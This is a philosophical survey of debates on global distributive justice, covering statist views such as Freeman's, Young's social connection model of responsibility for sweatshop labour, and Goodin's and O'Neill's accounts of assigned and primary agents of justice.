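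Freeman, in *The Social and Institutional Bases of Distributive Justice*, develops this argument by drawing on David Hume, who thought that economic life depends on conventions about property, transfer by consent and promises, and on a government to specify and enforce them. None of these conventions is natural. A society can let a patent last five years or fifty, for example, and it can allow or forbid a parent to leave everything to one child. It needs a standard for choosing among the possible rules, and Freeman thinks principles of distributive justice are that standard. In his view, people acquire claims by living under the rules and doing their share of the work. He sees no reason why the benefits should go on equal terms to people who take no substantial part in the institutions that produce them.

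This defense avoids the problem that border guards pose for Nagel and Blake. Freeman rejects coercion as the basis of distributive justice because that view makes a fair share look like compensation for lost freedom. He imagines a society in which everyone willingly does what justice requires. It would need little or no enforcement, but it would still have to decide how to distribute income, so the question of distribution cannot arise from enforcement.

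Freeman also allows foreigners more claims than Nagel does. He thinks global institutions must meet standards of economic justice, a broader category that includes distributive justice, and that some duties to relieve poverty may be global. On his view, the cocoa farmers in the earlier example could object to an unfair trade treaty, but they would have to claim a fair share of the product of their work from their own society. The buyer would owe them respect for their property and whatever the relief of poverty requires, but not a share that corrects for the inequality between the two countries.

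Abizadeh accuses Freeman of favoring the status quo. Rawls distinguished social cooperation from coordination, such as people following an absolute ruler's orders. Freeman agrees that cooperation includes fair terms. But if claims of justice arise only among people who cooperate in this sense, they arise only where people already treat one another fairly. Charles Beitz, an early cosmopolitan critic of Rawls, gave the example of slaves whose masters force them to contribute to an economy that gives them nothing in return. Few people have a stronger claim of justice than these slaves, yet they would have none on this view, because they are not cooperating on fair terms.

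Freeman surely does not mean this. He can reply that claims of justice presuppose shared institutions, whether or not they are fair. A slave society has a legislature and a law of property, so its slaves have claims against it. This answers the objection about unjust states, but it doesn't help with the islanders, who have no common institutions. Their complaint may be that nobody has made a property law, even though a principle for designing property law has nothing to apply to where there is none.

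Brian Barry tried to explain why trade alone creates no such complaint. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he notes that people traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, yet we would hardly think of the Beaker Folk of ancient Europe as forming a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. As Abizadeh reports his view, trade entitles each side only to a fair return. Abizadeh objects that this overlooks Rawls's reply to Nozick, which holds that nobody can say what a fair return is until the background conditions are fair. If a farmer accepts a low price for her cocoa because she has only one other offer, her acceptance doesn't show whether the price is fair.

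A more basic difficulty is what counts as a shared institution. In *Rawls*, Freeman contrasts relations within a society, which the society enforces, with relations between societies, which are normally voluntary. He adds that without social cooperation there would be no culture, morality or even language. In *Language requires what?*, Bertram (2008) points out that, together, these claims would make language depend on a coercive power, although stateless peoples have always talked and cooperated. He argues that if shunning and occasional retaliation count as enforcement, the international order has enforcement too, and cosmopolitans can claim that a global basic structure already exists. If only something like a state counts, much social cooperation has happened without enforcement.

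A commenter named Matt, who describes Freeman as his teacher and friend, replied that Freeman may be using "enforcement" in more than one sense. Language may depend on norms that people enforce somehow, while political cooperation needs something like a state. Another commenter, Lemuel Pitkin, suggested that even the simplest known societies enforce far more rules on their members than the international system does on states. That is plausible, but Freeman had claimed a difference in kind, and this is a difference of degree, which fits better with duties that grow as people come to share more institutions.

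### If a just global structure is impossible

A statist can grant that institutions are only a means to justice and still argue that this means is unavailable at the global level. Rawls thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars. If no just global basic structure is possible, it seems nobody can have a duty to create one.

Abizadeh doubts the prediction, which he thinks relies on an old-fashioned belief that sovereignty cannot be divided. He finds it more plausible that just institutions need a widely shared belief in people's freedom and equality, and that the world lacks one. But he sees no reason why that belief could not spread, and he thinks it arguably has been spreading since the Second World War.

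His main reply, which does not depend on this optimism, is that justice comes in degrees, so people who cannot achieve it in full should use second-best means to achieve some of it. Otherwise an ideal would make demands only on people who could realize it completely, which he calls absurd. For example, a country that can't afford a complete legal system still may not ignore murders.

Second-best means can backfire, though. Suppose the chocolate makers in one country agree to buy only from farms that pass a yearly labor inspection, and each farm has to pay for its own inspection. The smallest farms can't afford the fee, so the poorest growers lose their customers. Abizadeh's reply gives people a reason to look for partial measures, but they still have to find out whether a particular measure helps.

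Abizadeh's partial measures are institutional, but his argument also bears on private agents. Where no suitable institutions exist to take charge of distribution, private conduct may be one of the second-best means to justice. Nobody can calculate the distant effects of each deal, and a duty to discover the just price of cocoa would still be unworkable. But the buyer and its principal could follow simpler rules. For example, they could refrain from lobbying against a treaty that would give farmers access to a court, and pay their share of the cost if governments set up the court. Nor could they defend a low price by saying that the farmers have no claim to anything better.

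### Global bodies short of a state

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that people can owe foreigners more than humanitarian aid without owing them full equality. They distinguish strong from weak statism. Strong statism, which they find in Nagel, holds that people who do not share a state owe one another nothing beyond a humanitarian minimum. Weak statism holds only that duties of equality depend on a state. A weak statist can therefore accept that institutions short of a state create duties of intermediate strength, and Cohen and Sabel test this idea on cases involving the International Labor Organization and the World Trade Organization.

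Nagel thought a grower with a complaint about trade rules should take it to the government that accepted them. Cohen and Sabel, as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call this reply almost facetious. A government cannot choose which World Trade Organization rules to follow, and one that rejects them all loses access to the markets its people depend on. Because everybody knows that opting out "is not a real option", Cohen and Sabel see "a direct rule-making relationship" between global bodies and the citizens of different states. Nagel had already distinguished a strong incentive to join from an authority that can compel obedience. The distinction is sound, but it matters more to a government deciding whether to sign than to a grower who will live under the rules either way.

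Freeman grants that global trade rules are partly involuntary, and that this may give people claims of justice, perhaps even distributive ones. But he replies that a society's basic institutions, besides binding people who never agreed to them, structure daily life and influence what kind of people their members become. The World Trade Organization does not decide who inherits a farm in Ghana or what the village school teaches. This is a good reason to think that the duties it creates are weaker than those within a state, as Cohen and Sabel also believe.

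An intermediate duty might apply when a trade body considers a labeling rule that would cost large exporters almost nothing but take a tenth of a small farmer's income. Nobody would starve, so humanitarian duties do not settle the matter. A duty of equality would require the body's members to ask whether the whole trading system treats the farmers as equals. An intermediate duty might require them to hear the farmers' objections, give their losses some weight and choose a rule that costs the farmers less if it would serve the same purpose.

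Duties of this kind fall mainly on the people who make the rules. They have little bearing on the cocoa buyer when it negotiates a price, but much more if the buyer's principal helps draft the labeling rule or pays lobbyists to influence it. They offer less guidance where no global body is involved, as when a designer in Nairobi agrees by email to do a week's work for a shop in Oslo.

### Injustice from missing rules

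Miriam Ronzoni argues in *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice* that the absence of rules can itself be an injustice. She describes an imaginary society whose constitution guarantees equal opportunity and whose schools favor women. The women there are already well educated, because people expect a good wife to be a brilliant host and to teach her children. They are held back because people consider it unacceptable for a woman to enter public life. Neither the constitution nor the school system is unfair in itself, but together they do nothing about this obstacle. Ronzoni concludes that to judge a basic structure, we have to consider what its institutions leave alone as well as the institutions themselves.

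Ronzoni also gives the example of work before labor laws. Employers and workers in the new industrial cities could agree to almost anything, including child labor and dangerous conditions. Since no law regulated these contracts, they fell outside the basic structure in the strict legal sense. But in such an unequal society, the lack of labor law made the basic structure unjust, and trade unions fought to bring work under legal protection. Ronzoni thinks the same may be true of international agreements in which one side has far more power and expertise. The injustice may lie in the lack of any means to declare such agreements void.

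This lets her answer people who compare global bodies with private associations, such as clubs and churches, to which principles of distributive justice do not directly apply. A state can leave associations alone because other institutions limit what they do and correct the results where necessary, but no institutions do this for global bodies.

Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, therefore changes the question. Instead of asking whether an unjust global basic structure exists, she asks whether the conditions that would require people to create one exist. One sign is that states, firms or individuals are bargaining from very unequal positions. She discusses three possible cases:

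- Tax competition can leave governments unable to pay for justice at home.
- Escalating tariffs rise with each stage of processing. A country that admits cocoa beans freely but taxes imported chocolate gives growers' countries a reason not to build factories.
- Company relocations put pressure on workers and governments, because a firm that can move its plant can play one place off against another.

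Tax competition is the hardest of these for statists to dismiss. In *Global Tax Governance* (2014), Ronzoni addresses people who think that distributive justice applies within states but that states owe one another fair conditions. She argues that tax competition makes the global obligations on this view more demanding and that meeting them takes supranational institutions. Love's *Profit shifting and tax competition policy* compares planned reforms of global corporate taxation with the minimum conditions for background justice. None of this requires a world state. Ronzoni expects the remedies to vary with the problem and does not think they need to replace or override domestic institutions.

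Martin finds Ronzoni's test too loose. Ronzoni says people need new institutions when their dealings are so complex and intense that they are bound to erode fair background conditions. Martin replies that on Rawls's account ordinary dealings always erode those conditions, so almost any exchange across a border would meet the test. She also asks how global background justice can erode if no institution has ever provided it. If the damage is to conditions inside a state, she expects the state to repair it.

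Tax competition is a counterexample to that last point, because it takes away the revenue a state would need for the repair. The worry about ordinary dealings is more serious, but Ronzoni's words "complex and intense" do set a vague threshold. A tourist who haggles over a rug is well below it, while a firm that buys a third of a country's cocoa every year may be above it. Martin's own test is whether existing global institutions restrict people's freedom to deal on fair terms and deeply affect their life chances. That test is clearer, but it would not cover the case of the two islands, where the trouble comes from having no common institutions.

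Ronzoni writes about institutions, but her comparison with early factories also applies to the cocoa buyer. A mill owner in 1830 could not write a labor code alone, and he had no assurance that other mills would match him if he paid much higher wages. But he could see without a complete theory of fair wages that a decent law would keep small children away from the machines. Similarly, the buyer may not know what cocoa should cost and still recognize a term that no fair commercial law would enforce, such as a clause that forbids the farmers to sell to anyone else but lets the manufacturer cancel after the harvest without paying. If the absence of such a law is itself an injustice, the buyer cannot justify that clause by pointing out that it is legal.

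## Young's account of responsibility through participation

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young rejects the statist view that political institutions create obligations of justice. She argues that people have these obligations because they are socially connected, which means that in pursuing their own aims they affect the conditions under which others act. They set up courts and legislatures partly to meet obligations they already have. Like Abizadeh, Young treats institutions as a means to justice, but her main question is what individuals and organizations should do about injustice that crosses borders.

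Young also rejects the view, which she associates with Peter Singer, that everyone has identical obligations to all human beings and must reduce suffering wherever it occurs. She thinks that common humanity supports some duties, but that justice demands more and depends on a relationship. She bases her account of that relationship on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that agents have obligations to everyone whose activity they assume when they act. A shop that plans to sell ten thousand shirts in April assumes that people somewhere will sew them by March. On O'Neill's view, the shop therefore has moral obligations to those people, wherever they live.

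Nagel would reply that economic dealings, however extensive, don't give people a claim to be treated as equals. Young argues against him that people want governments because they already deal with one another and find that conflict and unequal power lead to violence and exploitation. Hobbes could agree but add that they only want to be safe, so Young's observation doesn't prove that claims of justice exist before governments do. But Young needs only a weaker claim than the one Nagel denies. She thinks people may expect fair terms from those they deal with, and her definition of injustice concerns domination and deprivation, not inequality as such.

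### How a shirt gets made

Young says structural injustice exists when the combined actions of many people within institutions put large groups "under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation", while giving others power over them or abundant resources. Deprivation here is a lack of the means to develop and use one's abilities, which is broader than hunger. Structural injustice results from many agents pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, which distinguishes it from an individual's crime or a government's deliberate repression.

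Her main example is the clothing industry of the early 2000s. Most sweatshop workers were women and girls, some only 13 or 14. In busy seasons they typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day, often for much less than the legal minimum wage. Employers commonly threatened or fired workers who tried to organize, and sometimes had them beaten.

The shops that sold the clothes rarely owned the factories. Young describes one supply chain, drawn from research by Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes from a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who organized a chain of small factories, which sent some of the work to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages often came to less than 6 percent of the retail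 price, or under $1.50 on a $25 shirt.

Suppose a seamstress has to work through the night to finish an order. The factory owner says that he is barely solvent and that a competitor will take the order if he delivers late. The exporter has a deadline from the importer, and the importer has one from the store. The store has no contract with the factory and often no legal responsibility for what happens there, and the shopper only bought a shirt.

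Legal minimum standards would protect decent employers from being undersold, and Young blames governments that tolerate sweatshops. She sees no excuse for the United States, where they also exist. But a poor country may be competing for investment with others that offer low taxes and little regulation, and low taxes leave it without money for inspectors.

Young only partly accepts some of these excuses. An owner who breaks labor law deserves punishment, however thin his margins are. But punishing him would not remove the pressures that produced the night shift, and she expects two new factories to open for each one that closes. She also observes that competition is fiercest at the bottom of the chain, while the big brands usually make large profits, a difference her critics later emphasized.

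### Liability and social connection

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It finds an agent whose action caused a harm, checks that the agent acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation, and then blames the agent or demands compensation. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault, as when someone has to pay for damage her property caused by accident. Young thinks every legal system needs this model, but that structural injustice requires a second one. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes. This is closer to the responsibility a teacher has for a class than to guilt. She contrasts the two models in five ways.

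When a court finds one person liable, it implies that others are not. Under the social connection model, others can still be responsible. In a sweatshop, the thugs who beat workers and the manager who hired them are guilty of crimes, but the brand that sells the clothes and its customers still share responsibility for the wider conditions.

Young also questions background conditions. A court usually treats a harm as a departure from a normal state of affairs and tries to restore that state. In the clothing industry, the normal state is part of the problem, because unemployment is normally so high that several people apply for every bad job, and brands normally give more attention and money to their image than to factory safety.

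Liability mostly concerns events that have ended, such as a robbery or an oil spill. Sweatshops are still operating, so Young focuses mainly on the future. She sees no point in seeking compensation from everyone in proportion to contributions nobody can measure.

In Young's model, responsibility is shared, a term she takes from the philosopher Larry May. Each person bears shared responsibility individually, although nobody can identify which part of the outcome that person produced. A company, by contrast, can be responsible for something without any particular employee being responsible for it.

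The last difference is that people can meet this responsibility only through collective action. A shopper who stops buying suspect clothes will not change conditions in any factory by herself. She has to join others in persuading the public, supporting unions or pressing governments and companies for new rules. The workers share this responsibility. Young points out that they have the strongest interest in change and know things that outsiders don't. She cites research finding that employers' monitoring schemes often fail or do harm when they leave workers out.

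This feature also answers part of Nagel's argument about assurance. Like him, Young thinks that one firm or shopper can do little alone, but she concludes that they should organize with others now, without waiting for a sovereign.

### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

Most people take part in many unjust structures, and Young admits that nobody can work on all of them. She proposed four parameters for deciding where to put one's effort. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarizes them from a talk she gave. Power is the capacity to change the process. Privilege is benefiting from it, which often brings resources to spare. Interest is having something to gain from change, and collective ability is access to organizations that can already act together. The four parameters might apply as follows to three people or firms connected to the same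 shirt.

| | Large retailer | Shopper | Garment worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Sets deadlines and chooses suppliers | Almost none alone | Little, and using it may cost her the job |
| Privilege | Profits from cheap labor | Gets cheaper clothes and may have time or money to spare | None from this process |
| Interest | Mixed, since it gains from low costs but wants to protect its brand | Weak | Very strong |
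| Collective ability | Can agree on terms with other retailers | May belong to a university, church or union that buys in bulk | Can organize with co-workers if the employer and police allow it |

The retailer has the most to do. It can give factories more time and ask its competitors to accept common standards. The shopper can do more as a member of a group or community than as a customer. In 2003, for instance, the Milwaukee city council voted unanimously to require that clothing for city staff come from manufacturers that met certain labor standards, and a resident could have helped by campaigning for the measure. The worker can tell outsiders what happens in the factory and join a union, though she may need money and publicity from outsiders to do so safely.

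At the talk, an IBM employee said she knew of no part of the company responsible for dealing with injustices in production. She suspected that the people in charge of brand image handled them. According to Carnegie Council, Young replied that some corporations had ethics offices, but that the pressure to act came mostly from outside. Her account has a gap here, because a retailer acts through its buyers and managers, and the parameters don't specify which part of the retailer's responsibility belongs to each of them.

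### Whether taking part is what matters

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. Activists who campaign against fur farming usually don't buy or wear fur. If only participants are responsible for changing a practice, these activists are wrong to think they have a responsibility to protest. Gunnemyr takes a more serious case from the political theorist Maeve McKeown, in which parents sell their teenage daughters into debt bondage in Thai brothels. If some outsiders could help end the practice with little sacrifice, it seems that they should, even though they have done nothing to sustain it.

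McKeown answers that the global economy connects everyone in it, so the outsiders are participants after all. Gunnemyr finds this hard to believe of someone whose only connection to the brothels is buying bread at a supermarket. He also imagines scientists who live entirely outside the global economy and invent something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories. They could introduce it without significant sacrifice, and he thinks they would have a responsibility to do so.

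Young could say that the scientists have only a humanitarian duty and that duties of justice belong to participants. That keeps her theory consistent, but her parameters mostly measure how much a person is able to do. Gunnemyr asks why ability should matter so much in deciding what participants must do and not at all in deciding who is responsible. One possible answer is that who is responsible and how much they must do often depend on different things. Parents are responsible for their child's schooling because she is their child, but how much they should pay toward it depends on what they can afford. This explains how Young's view could be true, but it gives no reason to excuse a capable bystander.

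The case against sufficiency is stronger. Young held that every participant has a responsibility to join with others for change. That seems to include a seamstress who would lose her job for speaking to a journalist and a single parent who buys cheap clothes between two shifts. Critics have said that this is too demanding and comes close to blaming victims. Young replied that people have considerable discretion in how they carry out their responsibilities, and that her model assigns no blame. But as Gunnemyr says, discretion is of little use to someone who has no safe option now and may never have one.

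He proposes two repairs. The first is that people with no reasonable opportunity to act have an excuse, as McKeown also suggests. The second is that everyone else's responsibility is pro tanto, meaning that it counts but other duties can outweigh it. A worker who could join a union, but whose children would go hungry if she lost her job, still has a reason to join, but her duty to her children outweighs it. Both repairs seem right, and Young could accept them without giving up much.

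Gunnemyr goes further and suggests that participation only appears to create responsibility, because participants usually meet some other condition. They may help to cause the injustice, be morally at fault for it, benefit from it, be able to reduce it, or belong to a community with its victims. This list is more useful than the concept of participation alone for agents who act on another's behalf. A retailer's purchasing agent may gain nothing from low wages in the factory, while the retailer gains a lot. The agent may also know how the factory meets its deadlines when the retailer does not.

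### Whether liability can do more

Barry and Ferracioli (2013) argue in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that Young made the liability model look weaker than it is. She assumed that people are liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without them. Lawyers widely reject that test. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it. Both are liable, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire. In the same way, a factory owner's guilt for an injury doesn't clear the companies that demanded faster delivery at a lower price.

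They also complain that Young never explains what it means to "contribute" to an injustice. Contributing could mean making a difference to the outcome, joining in a process that would have produced it anyway, or supplying a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. These definitions count different people as contributors. A shopper who buys one shirt probably makes no difference to how many the factory produces, but she may still count as joining in.

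Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, suggest extending liability to harms that an agent could reasonably have foreseen and could have avoided without great sacrifice, even if it did not intend them. The agent cannot plead ignorance if it could have learned the facts with reasonable effort, so part of its responsibility may be to find out more about its suppliers. A liable agent may have to pay toward a remedy even if it is not sufficiently at fault to justify punishment.

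This proposal works well for large buyers. A retailer that doubles an order and keeps the same delivery date can foresee what will happen in the factory, and a later date may cost it very little. The proposal works less well for a shopper, who can't tell from the label whether someone worked all night on the shirt. Young's second model is still useful for her, because she can support better rules without knowing which factory made her shirt.

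### Whether refusing blame lets people off

Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and that in a long supply chain they can always find someone. Barry and Ferracioli doubt that campaigns work this way. They think blaming Nike and other large corporations helped to mobilize ordinary customers, because it gave them an identifiable target whose products they were wearing. Neither side offers systematic evidence, and the effect of blame may depend on the audience, since an accusation that makes executives defensive could still attract students to a protest.

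The deeper problem concerns people who accept Young's argument and then do nothing. Martha Nussbaum raised it in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*. According to Gunnemyr, she argued that someone who puts off a responsibility for too long may become blameworthy for doing so. Barry and Ferracioli ask how Young would judge consumers and executives twenty years later if they had ignored her and millions had suffered as a result. If she disregarded their past inaction, nobody would lose anything by waiting. She would also be unfair to those who had acted. A country that spent its money on weapons could ask a more careful country to pay for improving workers' conditions because the careful country now had more to spend.

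Young said that people deserve criticism when they do nothing or act ineffectively, but she said little about how criticism differs from blame. Gunnemyr guesses that she meant something like a teacher's comments on a draft, which point out what is missing without accusing the student of anything. In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, Robin Zheng draws a similar distinction between summative criticism, which passes a final judgment on how someone has done, and formative criticism, which is meant only to help them do better.

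Formative criticism suits a shopper who has just learned how factories operate, but it is too mild for a retailer that has ignored the same advice every year since 2005. Young could concede Nussbaum's point without changing the core of her theory. A new chief executive is responsible for dealing with losses she did not cause, and shareholders can reasonably blame her if she ignores those losses. Similarly, people could become responsible for an unjust structure without fault and later be at fault for neglecting that responsibility. Gunnemyr warns that Young would then lose one of her replies to the charge that her theory is too demanding, since she could no longer say that failure carries no blame. But excusing people who cannot reasonably act would deal with the worst cases.

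### Injustice that powerful agents maintain

McKeown thinks Young was too gentle with the powerful. In a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), she divides structural injustice into three types:

- Pure structural injustice is unintended and unforeseeable, and no agent is able to remedy it without a complete change of the social structure.
- Avoidable structural injustice is foreseeable, and some agents could remedy it but fail to.
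- Deliberate structural injustice continues because powerful agents benefit from it and act to keep it going, although they could remedy it.

Young's housing example shows why the distinction matters. She described Sandy, a fictional single mother with a low-paid job who comes close to homelessness although nobody has notably wronged her. McKeown classes Sandy's situation as avoidable because landlords could charge less and evict fewer people, and governments know of policies that would help. McKeown cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who reports that 90 percent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers, compared with 10 percent of tenants. A program that gave legal aid to families in the South Bronx from 2005 to 2008 prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how many families would have kept their homes without the program, but it makes it hard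 to argue that nobody could have done anything.

McKeown puts sweatshops in the deliberate category. She says multinational clothing companies keep labor cheap by lobbying, writing the industry's standards and adopting weak codes of conduct. She thinks they are morally responsible for this and may deserve blame, whereas Young thought they shared a blameless responsibility with everyone else in the supply chain.

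This is a serious challenge because it concerns the example on which Young built her theory. She distinguished structural injustice from the wrongful acts of particular agents, and a company that works to keep wages low looks like an ordinary wrongdoer. McKeown would answer that the company still depends on a structure it does not fully control. Its plans can fail, and its power over workers depends on cooperation from governments, police, lenders and customers. That seems correct, but the label "deliberate" then covers firms that behave very differently. A brand that lobbies against a minimum wage is trying to keep workers weak. A brand that only buys from the cheapest supplier, and never asks why it is cheap, may fit the avoidable category better.

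Jude Browne, who edited the volume with McKeown, stays closer to Young. Browne suggests that the defining feature of structural injustice may be the difficulty of tracing it to anyone, and studies how injustices can shift between being structural and being someone's fault. The night shift could be an example. The problem looks structural while nobody knows why the factory runs all night. But if the retailer's records show that its staff changed the order late to save a few hundred dollars, knowing this would cause the extra shift, that part of the problem is the retailer's fault. The low wages and high unemployment around the factory still can't be attributed to any single person or company.

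### Acting through a job

Even with excuses and degrees of blame added, Young's account gives people little idea of how much to do. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, finds the four parameters useful but notes that they do not specify how much time, effort and money anyone should spend. One shopper might sign a petition every year while another gives up her weekends, and both could claim to have met their responsibility.

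Zheng proposes that people are responsible for unjust structures through their social roles, such as teacher, parent, employee or citizen. A role is a set of expectations that comes with a person's relationships to others and that people enforce with rewards and penalties. People together make up the social structure by performing their roles, so an employee can't escape responsibility by saying her own conduct makes no difference.

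Roles leave room for judgment, since no list of expectations covers every decision. Each person therefore needs a view of what it takes to perform the role well, which Zheng calls a role-ideal. She thinks everyone's role-ideal should include some thought about how the role contributes to injustice, and that people should push the role's boundaries where that would help. For example, a university dean may sympathize with a reform but face pressure from other administrators. Without leaving their own roles, professors can sign an open letter and students can protest, which gives the dean more room to act.

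This fills the gap the IBM employee noticed. Suppose a purchasing manager at a clothing company must buy ten thousand shirts by April for at most $6 each. Her instructions probably don't cover how early to place the order or whether to ask who will do the sewing. She can order earlier and ask about the sewing without waiting for the company to open an ethics office. The demand is also manageable, because she is doing work she would have to do anyway.

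Zheng considers the objection that some roles are unjust in themselves. She replies that performing such a role well may mean working to abolish it. She also accepts that people will disagree about what a good citizen or a good teacher does, and says that settling this is not the job of a theory of responsibility. That is a large concession for partial agents, because the company may firmly believe that a good purchasing manager gets the lowest price, and it can replace her if she disagrees. Zheng's example of a whistleblower at the US National Security Agency, who appeals to principles that the agency has sworn to protect, doesn't help much with a company that openly aims at profit.

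It would also be dishonest for the manager to secretly pay $7 a shirt because she thinks the workers should have more. She would be spending her employer's money on her own view of justice, with no assurance that the extra dollar would reach the workers. Zheng's model more plausibly supports open pressure. She can tell her employer what its deadlines do to the factory, propose better terms and refuse orders that require abuse.

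### What remains of the permission to take sides

Young's model allows a partial agent to continue much of its ordinary work. A purchasing agent may compare suppliers, ask for a discount and keep its principal's highest price secret. On Young's account, most people contribute to structural injustice by following accepted rules, and they are not usually to blame for it. She also thinks one buyer's restraint changes little.

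The liability model still applies alongside Young's, so the agent may not arrange or conceal violations of labor law, even where nobody enforces it. Barry and Macdonald's proposed extension adds a further limit. Suppose giving the factory two more weeks would cost the retailer $300, and the factory will otherwise make its staff work through several nights. The harm is foreseeable and cheap to avoid, so the agent has no good reason to insist on the earlier date. But no single buyer can cheaply raise wages throughout the region, so the retailer's responsibility there is to work with others, as clothing brands and unions did on factory safety in the Bangladesh Accord of 2013.

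Young's account makes some lawful services to a principal much harder to defend. If the agent moves orders away from every factory whose workers form a union, or helps the retailer lobby against labor inspections, it obstructs the collective action that Young thinks the retailer ought to join. In McKeown's terms, it helps turn an avoidable injustice into a deliberate one. The retailer's power depends on people who carry out such instructions. It would depend in the same way on an AI system that placed its orders, regardless of who was accountable for what the system did.

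The cocoa buyer from the earlier example could therefore offer the farmers much the same price on Young's view as on Nagel's, but would need a different defense. On Nagel's view, the buyer can say that the farmers have no claim to better terms, while on Young's it has to say that its principal cannot correct the terms alone and is working with others to change the conditions that make the farmers accept them. The buyer can't honestly say this if its principal has bought cocoa there for ten years and never joined any such effort.

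## Who must act when no institution has the task

Young assigns responsibility for an unjust structure to the people who take part in it. In 1988, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued instead that everyone has general duties toward everyone else, and that special duties are a way of dividing up the work. A doctor's duty to her own patients, for example, is the part of a general duty to the sick that a hospital has assigned to her because patients do better that way. Goodin calls this the assigned responsibility model. It gives partial agents a reason to look after their own side, and it has consequences for people whom nobody is assigned to look after.

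### Lifeguards, doctors and states

Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. None of them is clearly the closest or the strongest, and if they all dive in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the rescue is her job. Goodin says her special duty comes entirely from her appointment. The town may have hired her because she swims well, but an equally good swimmer nearby does not have the same duty. If she is incompetent, the town should replace her, but during a rescue the others should nearly always leave it to her.

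Work often goes better when it is divided like this, because people can specialize and nobody can keep track of the details of very many cases at once. A patient, for example, is safer with one doctor than with a few minutes from every doctor in the hospital. Goodin adds that in some processes, such as a trial or a child's upbringing, each person needs someone on their side.

Goodin thinks national borders serve to match each person with a state that will protect her. States don't treat citizens better than foreigners in every respect, as they would if compatriots simply mattered more to one another. A government may conscript its citizens or commandeer their trucks, but it may not do this to foreigners living abroad. US law limited the damages from a nuclear accident to $560 million, and he says international law would not have accepted that limit if a meltdown near Detroit had polluted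 Canada.

A state might instead resemble a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin objects that such a club would have to admit foreign workers who had contributed for years, which many states refuse to do. It could also expel citizens born with disabilities so severe that they would always cost more than they contributed, and almost everyone is glad that states don't do this. On Goodin's model, a state may not abandon a disabled citizen, because it has the task of protecting her.

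### People without a protector

If each government pleads for its own citizens, governments can look after everyone, provided that everyone has a government willing to plead for them. Some people don't have one. A man may lose his citizenship when his country breaks up and neither successor state accepts him, or he may hold a passport from a government that is trying to kill him.

Goodin says that a person whom no assigned agent protects becomes the residual responsibility of all. The duty to protect that person returns to everyone able to help, whether the task was never assigned or the assigned agent has failed. Goodin compares this person to a hospital patient with an acute illness whom a clerk forgot to put on any doctor's list. Until someone corrects the list, all the hospital's doctors are responsible for her, and none of them may ignore her on the assumption that she is somebody else's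 patient.

The stateless man will find it hard to invoke this duty, because it belongs to states as a group and he cannot insist that Portugal in particular admit him. But Goodin concludes that a state that takes him in does its own citizens no wrong, and that no state may press its citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no advocate. Citing Wasserstrom, he similarly argues that lawyers may fight as hard as they can for their clients only if everyone has a lawyer.

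This condition gives a partial agent something fairly specific to check. A landlord's lawyer who faces a tenant who has no lawyer can still claim the unpaid rent, but she should probably not use a filing deadline he has never heard of to keep him from telling his side. Goodin doesn't say how far she must hold back, which presumably depends on how well the judge looks after tenants without lawyers.

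Agents who want to be free from protecting everyone themselves must help provide protectors. Goodin says that bathers who want to swim without watching out for one another have a duty to appoint a lifeguard, and that states that want to favor their own citizens have a duty to make sure everyone has a competent protector. A country with many poor people and little revenue is like a lifeguard with five miles of beach and no boat. Goodin thinks other states should either assist such a country or change which people each state is responsible for.

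Critics have replied that a poor country could then solve its problem by volunteering to become a rich country's colony. Goodin answers that his model would justify this only if the inhabitants cared little about governing themselves and the colonial power really protected them, and that anyone who finds the proposal absurd doubts one or the other. Another worry is whether well-off Swedes, who know their welfare state will feed their children if they don't, should send all the family's food to people abroad whom nobody else will feed. Goodin says they shouldn't, because the main backup duty is to organize politically so that the whole community helps. This brings him close to Young's idea of shared responsibility.

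How much outsiders must do when a state collapses depends on how demanding people's general duties to one another are. Goodin thinks a state's duties to its citizens are ultimately everyone's duties to everyone, so outsiders inherit all of them. On Nagel's narrower view of what foreigners owe one another, outsiders would have to help feed a girl in the collapsed state but perhaps not pay for her secondary school. Goodin's model explains how to distribute duties, but it can't settle this disagreement about which duties exist.

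### Firms where the state is weak

Even if everyone able to help has a duty to do so, someone must act first. Onora O'Neill addresses this problem by distinguishing primary from secondary agents of justice. *Ranking Agents of Justice* (Williams, 2018) explains that O'Neill's primary agents can determine how a society puts principles of justice into practice, while her secondary agents contribute by complying with what primary agents require of them. For example, a labor ministry that sets a minimum wage is a primary agent, and a factory that pays it is a secondary agent.

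Most theories assume that states are the primary agents of justice. O'Neill (2012), in *Global justice*, complains that even philosophers with cosmopolitan principles take this for granted or offer too little argument for it. The assumption is plainly a problem when a state is unjust, but O'Neill (2001), in *Agents of Justice*, draws attention to states that are merely weak. If the ministry never sets a wage or sends an inspector, a factory can meet every state requirement and contribute nothing to justice. O'Neill argues that companies and other bodies can do more in such places, and that this ability gives them duties. She points out that companies have many aims besides profit and enough influence to make a society more or less just. But she still thinks that states are the best primary agents available, even though they often do the job badly.

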